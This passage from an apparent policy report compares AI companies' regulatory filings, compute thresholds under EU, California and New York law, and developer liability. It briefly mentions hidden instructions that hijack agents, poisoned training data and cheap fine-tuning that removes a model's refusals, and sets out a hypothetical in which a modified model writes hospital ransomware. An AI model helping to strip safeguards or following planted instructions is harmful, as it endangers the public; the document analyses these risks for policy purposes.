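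After the administration published the plan, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations, such as faster permits for data centres and energy projects, reflected the company's comments. Google had also asked for faster permits, so the overlap doesn't show that either company's filing influenced the plan.

Some federal consultations in 2026 have covered narrower technical questions. In January, CAISI requested information on the security of AI agents, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted over 80 substantive responses, on problems such as poisoned training data and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. CAISI also took comments until the end of March on a draft guide to benchmark testing, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark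 Evaluations*. These consultations may affect how evaluators test models, but they are less useful for learning which models companies think the law should cover.

### Positions compared

The table covers the 2024 and 2025 consultations. "Silent" means the company's filing took no position on the subject. A dash means the company may have taken a position in a part of its comments that the table does not draw on. The last three rows are based on summaries by the Open Source Initiative, each only a sentence or two long.

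| Company | Release strategy at the time | Thresholds | Liability | Evaluation | Open weights | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (2024) | Open | Rejects training compute as a measure of risk | Divide responsibility among developers and users, with a focus on end use | Common standards, no binding law yet | Minimise restrictions | Wants consistent federal standards |
| OpenAI (2024 and 2025) | Mostly closed | Development cost of hundreds of millions of dollars (2024) | Silent (2024); protection for companies in a voluntary scheme (2025) | Assess costly models before release (2024); voluntary federal testing (2025) | Open and closed models both needed | Silent (2024); in favour (2025) |
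| Anthropic (2025) | Closed | Silent on training compute | Silent | More government testing; mandatory if evidence shows critical risks | Export limits on certain weights | Silent |
| Google (2024 and 2025) | Mostly closed | Often prefers technical standards | — | Shared standards for national security risks | Assess benefits and risks (2024) | In favour (2025) |
| IBM (2024 and 2025) | Mostly open | — | — | — | Protect open innovation; no export controls on weights | In favour (2025) |
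| Microsoft (2024) | Both | — | — | — | Support open development; target specific risks | — |
| Hugging Face (2024) | Hosts open models | — | — | Standards for best practice | Supports open models | — |
| Andreessen Horowitz (2024) | Invests in AI companies | — | — | — | Do not single out open models | — |

### How much release strategy predicts

A company's release strategy predicts what it says about open weights better than it predicts its other positions. The companies that published or hosted open weights defended them warmly, while OpenAI and Google were more guarded. Only Anthropic, the company closest to being purely closed, proposed a new limit, and IBM, which had far more invested in openness, opposed a similar one. Even this contrast is imperfect, because an export control can stop a company from sending private weights to a foreign data centre, so a closed developer might support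 one to prevent theft. None of these companies asked for a general ban on publishing weights in the United States.

Companies' positions on whether federal law should preempt state laws didn't vary with release strategy. OpenAI, Google and IBM all wanted to override state laws, and Meta wanted federal legislation to avoid a "fragmented regulatory environment". Anthropic was the exception, in that it didn't mention the subject. The two kinds of developer probably agreed because a company that operates nationwide has to comply with every state's law, whether it publishes its weights or sells access to its models.

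On evaluation, the important difference is between OpenAI and Anthropic, both closed-weight developers. OpenAI's 2025 scheme was "purely voluntary", while Anthropic was prepared to accept a legal duty. OpenAI was closer to Meta, which wanted standards but not binding law, than to Anthropic. The election donations and the split over the Massachusetts bill show the same division.

The evidence on thresholds is weaker. Meta's objection to counting compute fits its position as an open-weight developer, since others can keep training its models after release. But Google, whose best models were closed, was also sceptical of legal thresholds. OpenAI's alternative was more similar to a compute threshold than it looks, because computing power accounts for much of the cost of an expensive model.

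On liability, the filings fit the economic theory quite well. Meta couldn't supervise the people who downloaded its models, and it wanted the law to focus on how they used them. Databricks, a data company that had also published a model, likewise wanted obligations to fall on whoever deploys a model. OpenAI could offer the government access to models that nobody else controlled, and it asked for legal protection in exchange. Each company proposed an arrangement that would reduce its own legal exposure, and release strategy affected which arrangement it chose. Few filings take a clear position, though, so one more could change this conclusion.

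### What filings leave out

Comparing filings from different years can mislead because companies write for the government in office. In 2024 OpenAI "strongly" supported the work of the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it opened its comments with a quotation from President Trump and suggested "reimagining" the institute. Anthropic praised the administration's energy policy before asking the administration to expand it. A company's silence on an issue is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic may have had no view on preemption in March 2025, or it may have avoided disagreeing with the White House to keep attention on its requests about testing and chips.

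Submissions can also use similar language to support different policies. Google wanted a "risk-based approach" that regulated particular applications, so that a medical tool would face stricter rules than autocorrect. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked NTIA for a risk-based approach that considered how open a model was. Meta also wanted policy to depend on risk, but argued that the government should not focus on whether a developer had released the weights. A researcher who coded all three as supporting risk-based regulation would miss the disagreement over whether openness should affect regulation, which matters most for open models.

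Public comments are only part of what companies tell officials, and the lobbying disclosures reveal little about the rest. On the day Nvidia launched its security alliance in July 2026, Tech Brew's *An open and not-so-shut debate* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both privately lobbied for tighter restrictions. OpenAI had just signed the letter defending open weights. The article did not specify the restrictions, which could have included mandatory testing, so it does not contradict Anthropic's statement that it never sought a ban. OpenAI's 2025 comments, which praised both kinds of model, gave little reason to expect such lobbying.

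Companies also change their public positions. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing recent state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, into federal law and then preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). It had also wanted preemption in 2025, but in return for a voluntary scheme. A federal law based on the state rules would set minimum requirements for every company it covered, which a voluntary scheme could not do. Anthropic's 2025 filing made mandatory testing conditional on evidence of critical risks, but by July 2026 the company wanted it for all sufficiently capable models.

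In its 2024 comments, OpenAI told NTIA that it would not deploy models that its Preparedness Framework rated "High" or "Critical", or even train "Critical" ones, unless safeguards could bring the risk down to "Medium". In 2026, its Astra model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so the company had trained a kind of model that it had told the government it would normally avoid. OpenAI did not necessarily break its word, because the 2024 statement allowed for safeguards and the company was free to redefine its levels in the meantime. But an agency that had accepted the statement in place of a rule could not have held OpenAI to the original definition.

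## Compute thresholds and exemptions for open models

Very few of the three million public models on Hugging Face could help anyone cause a catastrophe, so a safety law needs a quick way to exclude the rest. Meta told the US government in 2024 that training computation was a poor measure of risk. The European Union, California and New York have all used it anyway, but they set different thresholds and treat open models differently.

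### Estimating training computation

To find out whether a law covers its model, a developer estimates the FLOP it will use in training and compares the total with the law's line. The usual estimate for a language model is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

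Meta trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 but well under the American threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Mistakenly counting all the parameters would give a figure six times the threshold.

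The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The Commission uses it because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

### The European lines

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The developer must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer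 can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for classing a model as general-purpose. The Commission raised the threshold tenfold after a public consultation, explaining that the smaller models it had used as examples came from universities and research non-profits, which the Act was not meant to cover.

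The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, when France, Germany and Italy were arguing that developers of such models should regulate themselves. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), which also reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. An update would presumably raise the threshold. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably still exceed it, so the change would mainly benefit developers somewhat behind them, including many that publish weights.

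The developer of a free and open-source model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP of compute does not have to produce the technical documentation, but still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training data. This exemption does not apply above 10^25 FLOP, so Llama 3.1 would have the same safety duties as a closed model of its size. DeepSeek-V3 could be exempt from the documentation requirement if its licence qualified.

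### California's two tests

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The law covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and places heavier duties on those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Smaller developers publish a much simpler report, with details such as the model's release date and intended uses. All frontier developers must report serious incidents.

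The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators raised the revenue test from the $100 million in an earlier version in response to opponents. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. A state department will instead recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them.

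Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised its focus on large companies. The San Francisco Public Press called Anthropic the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, and found that it had spent $200,000 on lobbying over it. Anthropic wrote that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes, and that the bill's requirements would formalise what it and many competitors already did. It would therefore have paid little to comply, as the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict of a supporter. But the revenue test also spared smaller competitors, which a company trying to burden start-ups would not want.

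The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wanted the law to cover risky models regardless of the developer's size, citing DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. This change would have widened the law, but the groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, so they may have cared more about weakening its duties than extending them. They also asked the legislature to clarify that developers were not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified, which would have helped open-weight developers most.

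SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. The law's security duty covers only unreleased weights, so a developer can comply with it and still publish a model later. Meta's advertising revenue places it among the developers with stricter duties, even if its open models earn nothing. A small open-weight developer such as Arcee AI is unlikely to meet either the compute or the revenue threshold.

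### How New York's definition changed

New York's RAISE Act originally counted a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. It also covered any model distilled from such a model, according to an earlier text published by the New York State Senate. This clause could have applied to a small, cheap model whose abilities came from a large one.

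The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, opposed the bill in June 2025. It called the FLOP count "a bad proxy for actual risk", because training becomes more efficient over time, and warned of a "de facto ban" on large open models (AI Alliance, 2025). The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* objected to the $100 million threshold, arguing that start-ups could exceed it as their training costs accumulated. Encode, which supported the bill, replied that none of the bill's requirements was incompatible with open source. The bill did not single out open weights, but it forbade releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Since users can strip the safeguards from published weights, a model that met this standard as a closed product might have failed it if released openly.

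Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it, and signed the new version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the new version keeps the 10^26 compute threshold but replaces the old definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. It also drops the cost test, the distillation clause, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the annual independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

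Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the campaign against the original bill, and Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying spending on similar bills. The $500 million revenue test did not help Alphabet or Meta, whose revenues are far higher, though both gained from lower penalties and the end of the audits. The test helped companies with large investments but little revenue, the kind venture capitalists own. But lobbying does not fully explain Hochul's proposal, which went further than the state's own technology lobby had asked, according to sources cited in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

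The final text also specifies whose computation counts when one company builds on another's model. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a similar count in California. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a start-up that downloads a frontier model and adjusts it slightly does not inherit the original developer's duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts other developers' models does not inherit them either. This protects Hugging Face and the cloud companies.

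| Law | Compute line | Company test | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | None | Exempt from documentation if the licence and release qualify |
| AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25, or designation | None | No exemption |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No exemption |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No exemption |

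### What the count misses

Distillation lets a developer get much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens uses about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold. The total is the same whether the tokens come from ordinary web pages or from the answers of a far better model. New York's distillation clause addressed this, though enforcing it would have required evidence of where a developer got its training data.

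Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous with almost no computation. In Europe, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Training it on 100 harmful examples of 1,000 tokens each, which may be enough to undo its refusals, would take about one fifty-millionth of that. The rule therefore doesn't cover anyone who has only removed a model's safeguards.

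A model can also perform better if it spends more computation on each answer. Writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much computation as writing 1,000, but it doesn't change the amount used in training. Closed-weight developers can limit how long customers let a model work, but open-weight developers can't, so their pre-release tests may understate what a user with plenty of chips will get from the model.

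A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient, and cover more and more unremarkable ones as computing becomes cheaper. Closed-weight developers have the most reason to worry about missed models, because an efficient open competitor might escape rules that bind them. Excess coverage is more of a problem for open-weight developers a few months behind the frontier, which could face the duties without having the most dangerous models.

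### Testing capabilities or measuring companies

A capability test would apply duties to any model that could, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack, however little computation went into training it. Amodei's proposal to require testing of all sufficiently capable models takes this approach. Özcan and colleagues suggest releasing models in tiers, with developers opening a model further only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. They call model size an imperfect but useful proxy, and note that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others.

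Capability thresholds are hard to apply because somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested. The Commission chose a simple criterion partly to spare testing for the many small developers who only need to know that the rules don't apply to them. A developer also can't use a capability test to learn its duties before training begins. The result may depend on how hard the evaluators try, and the developer has a reason to prefer a low score. Officials would also have to choose the benchmark, which could change which models the rules cover. GLM-5.3 beat the best closed models on one hacking test but trailed them by months overall.

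Company-size tests are much easier to apply, since revenue appears in a company's accounts. Amodei has defended exemptions for companies below a certain revenue as a way to protect start-ups. But after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, Newsom convened a California expert working group that called general company-size tests "generally undesirable", because a small company can build a dangerous model and a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem by also setting a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It only partly avoids the first, because a small company above that threshold has lighter duties and one below it has none.

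The working group recommended using several measures and being ready to replace them. The AI Act already allows this. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can consider benchmarks, energy use, cost and reach, including whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. That last criterion suits closed models better, since nobody has to register to run downloaded weights. But each additional criterion gives officials more discretion and makes developers less certain whether they are covered. In its plans for 2026, the Commission gave low priority to developing the systemic-risk criteria, so for now the compute threshold mostly determines which models are covered.

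### Exemptions as a second threshold

An exemption for open models adds another threshold, based on how open a release is. A developer can avoid some duties by keeping its model below the compute threshold or by making the release open enough to qualify for the exemption, whichever costs less.

The European exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, and charging for the model can also disqualify it. The permissive licence on Meta's small Muse Glimmer model would probably qualify. The licence on Muse Spark Open probably would not, because large companies need a separate agreement to deploy that model.

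Developers don't have to publish their training data to qualify for the exemption, though they must still publish the summary required of all general-purpose developers. A developer can therefore qualify without giving outsiders enough to reproduce or fully inspect the model. A stricter definition would require developers to disclose more, but perhaps few companies would accept it, since none of the sixteen open releases that Mozilla examined met the Open Source Initiative's standard on data.

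### A game about openness

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, use game theory to study how strict such a definition should be. In their game, a generalist has built a general-purpose model, and a specialist can adapt it for a particular field, such as medicine. Before they move, a regulator sets an openness threshold, θ, between 0 (unreleased) and 1 (fully open), and a penalty, p, which represents the cost of the duties from which open models are exempt.

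The players first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. Openness makes improvement cheaper for the specialist but leaves it to pay for running the model. The generalist saves on hosting and gains some reputation, but gives up revenue and has to pay for documenting and releasing the model. Given the division of revenue, it prefers meeting the threshold to staying closed when

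p > θ × (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

Here α₀ is the model's original performance and α₁ is its performance after the specialist's work. δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, ε is the value of the reputation it gains from openness, and c is the cost of running the model, all per unit of performance. The right-hand side is what the generalist loses by opening the model to level θ.

Suppose α₀ is 1, δ is 0.8, ε and c are both 0.1, and the division of revenue is fixed. These numerical values are made up.

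| Openness required (θ) | Penalty (p) | Generalist's best choice | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | Closed | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Open to 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Closed, and pay the penalty | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Withdraw the model | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the model less open, because the generalist would rather pay the penalty than comply. Qiu and colleagues call this a deadweight loss, since the generalist is worse off and nobody gets better access. If the threshold and the penalty are both high, the generalist may not release the model at all.

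The effect also depends on how good the model is. If it is weak, a moderate rule can leave both players better off, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share. A generalist with a strong model earns plenty by keeping it closed, so it takes a larger penalty to make the generalist open it, and the specialist then gains at the generalist's expense. This suggests that the European exemption will have little effect on the leading closed developers. The paperwork it removes costs little compared with their revenue, and their best models are too large to qualify. The exemption is more likely to persuade a company that already plans to publish a smaller model to choose a more permissive licence.

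In the table, the generalist that complies opens its model to exactly 0.2, since more openness would only cost it money. If regulators measure openness badly, this incentive to do the minimum encourages companies to be open in name only. The game reduces openness to a single score, but a real developer can choose which weights, code and data to release and on what licence terms, and would pick the cheapest combination that still earned the exemption.

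Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly assume openness and higher performance are good and leave out safety risks. Their specialist always puts the model to productive use. If a third player could use the published weights in an attack, a rule that benefited both companies might still harm the public.

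## Who is liable when a released model causes harm

Compute thresholds determine which developers have safety duties, but not who is liable if someone later uses a model to hurt people. In the United States, liability depends mostly on state tort law, which judges have had few chances to apply to AI models. Since 2024, legislators have proposed both increasing and reducing developers' liability.

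### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody is hurt as a result. The victim has to prove both the carelessness and its link to the injury. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that skipping a precaution is careless when

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss. Suppose a $2 million test would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by half a percentage point. The test would save $5 million on average, so by this standard a developer should run it.

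A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care. In a private lawsuit, the court decides whether the defendant owed the victim this duty, which may be unclear if the two had no dealings with each other. A legislature can also write a duty of care into a statute and let an official enforce it before anyone is hurt.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to a few very dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Product liability, which covers defective goods, lies between strict liability and negligence. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would apply product liability to AI systems and let officials and private parties sue developers, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, one test is whether the developer took reasonable care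 over the design, as in negligence law.

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets conditions set in advance. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, which VentureBeat covered in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods. How much the public loses from a safe harbour depends on how demanding its conditions are and how much liability it removes.

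### One attack through two models

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write ransomware that closes a group of hospitals for three weeks, at a cost of $40 million. A large developer made the model, a two-person start-up fine-tuned it for security testers, and another company hosted the fine-tuned version. After the fine-tuning, the model stopped refusing most hacking requests.

If the model is closed, the start-up fine-tuned it through the developer's paid service, and the criminal reached it through the start-up's app. The developer could have screened the training examples, tested the modified version or cut off access when the requests began to look like an attack. The developer also has records, which the hospitals' lawyers can demand.

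If the model is open, the start-up downloaded the weights, modified them on rented chips and posted its version on a model-sharing site. The criminal then ran a copy at home. The developer's last chance to prevent the harm was before it released the weights, and its main evidence is its own test results.

| Party | Control | Evidence | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, closed model | Until the attack | Requests, answers, account details | High |
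| Developer, open model | Until publication | Pre-release tests | High |
| Start-up, closed model | Until the attack, through its app | Training examples, customer records | Very low |
| Start-up, open model | Until it posts its version | Training examples | Very low |
| Host, closed model | Can shut down the service | Technical logs | High |
| Host, open model | Can delete the page | Uploader's account, download counts | Varies |
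| Criminal | Full | Own computer, if police find it | Almost none |

The criminal is most to blame in both cases, but the hospitals are unlikely to recover much from him, and a $40 million judgment would bankrupt the start-up. The hospitals therefore have good reason to sue the developer. They would argue that the closed model's developer ignored warnings in its own records. Against the open model's developer, they would have to argue that it was careless to publish the weights because anyone could cheaply remove the safeguards.

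Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime, but less so if the crime was foreseeable. Researchers have repeatedly shown that fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals, which makes misuse easier to foresee. The developer could reply that the criminal would otherwise have used another open model. In court, this marginal-risk argument would be an argument about causation.

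Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that rules on original developers can fail because companies that build on their models may add abilities or weaken safeguards. They consider placing duties directly on those companies. In the example, such a duty might have made the start-up more careful, but it would not have covered the hospitals' bills.

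The closed developer could also have used a contract to make the start-up cover any claims. A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, includes a finding that frontier developers routinely shift liability to their business customers this way. According to the finding, this is a mismatch, because only the developer has full access to the design choices and test results that determine whether a model is safe.

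### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first major American bill to deal with harm from modified frontier models. Its final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

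The duty also covered modified copies. If a company spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, the original developer remained responsible for the result. A company that spent more and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible instead. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of either amount, so the original developer would have had to guard against their removal. European law doesn't expressly make either the original developer or whoever removed the safeguards responsible in that case.

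Wiener amended the bill repeatedly. The first version also covered any model that performed as well as one above the compute threshold, which alarmed start-ups. He replaced that clause with the cost test. He limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled. In August he dropped a proposed new regulator and the threat of perjury charges for false safety certifications. He also replaced a requirement for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with the more familiar standard of reasonable care. The attorney general could now seek penalties mainly after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, with damages on top.

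The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it because she thought it would hurt academic research and open models. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also opposed it. The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

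Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", words the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted in its analysis of SB 53, which followed a year later. SB 53 creates no new liability for the harm that models cause.

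### Who opposed it

Meta argued that it couldn't foresee or control everything people did with a published model, and that holding it liable for their actions would discourage open release. Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned hard against the bill, made a similar argument and added that start-ups depended on free models. These objections follow directly from the companies' businesses, since Meta publishes weights and Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that use them.

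OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill, although their best models were closed. Google sent Wiener a letter setting out its concerns. OpenAI wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, and that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever its offices were.

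SB 1047 would have made publishing weights riskier, and the theory of raising rivals' costs suggests that a closed developer might have welcomed that. But the bill would also have exposed OpenAI and Google to lawsuits, which they may have feared more in 2024 than competition from Meta's free models.

Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support the bill if Wiener changed it. It wanted him to remove the new regulator and most of the enforcement that could happen before any harm occurred. Developers would instead be liable if a catastrophe happened, and a court could consider the quality of their safety plan when deciding whether they had taken reasonable care. After the August amendments, which met some of these requests, Anthropic wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but it said it was not certain of this and did not endorse the bill. Elon Musk endorsed it five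 months after his company xAI had published the weights of its Grok-1 model.

LawAI, a legal research group, criticised the bill from the other side in a commentary. It argued that developers should pay for a catastrophe even if the attorney general could not prove that their safety plans were inadequate, because otherwise they might focus on satisfying the rules rather than on making their models safe.

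### Illinois and other states

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms unless they had caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a report on each model. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by AI acting with no meaningful human intervention. The protection would therefore not have covered the ransomware attack on the hospitals, which a person directed.

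The conditions suited open-weight developers. A developer had to follow its protocol only until it released the model, and had to describe how it would monitor for harm only if it deployed the model itself. A company that published weights would have met the conditions easily and avoided much of its potential liability.

Yet OpenAI was the bill's best-known supporter. One way for a developer to qualify was to publish a similar protocol and agree to let a federal agency evaluate its models. That is close to the bargain OpenAI proposed to the Trump administration in 2025, when it asked for liability protection in exchange for voluntary testing.

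Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. The company instead supported SB 3261, which required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for certain injuries to children. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are not usually judged by whether they acted intentionally or recklessly, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI.

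The two companies disagreed for about a month. In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). It said that it had backed SB 3444 for other reasons and that people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for support. But in April its spokesperson had defended the bill's approach to Wired without objecting to the safe harbor, the bill's main provision.

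Both companies then endorsed SB 315, the successor to SB 3261, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and victims have no right to sue under it. The law therefore largely avoids the question of liability that had divided the two companies.

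OpenAI's position kept changing. In June, the company proposed a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed it and described liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the framework's backstop and the hardest part to define.

Other states have considered expanding liability. New York's A 8833 would make developers of very large models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who weren't using the models, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). The hospitals in the example weren't users, since they hadn't agreed to any terms of service. LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) summarises a bill that would let people injured by AI sue its developer, whose defences would include the user's negligence. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has worked with legislators in both states. He told What's Up Newp, a local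 news site, that current laws don't always hold developers and deployers accountable when innocent people are hurt.

### Duties of care in Washington

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a federal duty of care. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps. In a negligence suit, by contrast, the victim has to prove that the company was careless, and can sue only after the harm has occurred.

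The duty would have covered the most advanced models, which, according to Stan's account, come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so at first it would have bound mainly closed-weight developers. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. No text was published, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether this included the right to sue under state law. According to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), the negotiations had stalled by the end of the month.

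On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act was meant to clarify who is liable when AI agents cause harm.

The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in November, relies on penalties paid to the government. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but doesn't mention compensation for victims. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to add their own protections. The sponsors were still seeking comments on the text.

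### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under existing law over the July attack on Hugging Face, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal claim about interference with rights the whole community shares. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

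The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. The total depends on how the court counts violations. A thousand would cost the defendants $5 million combined, and a million would cost them $5 billion.

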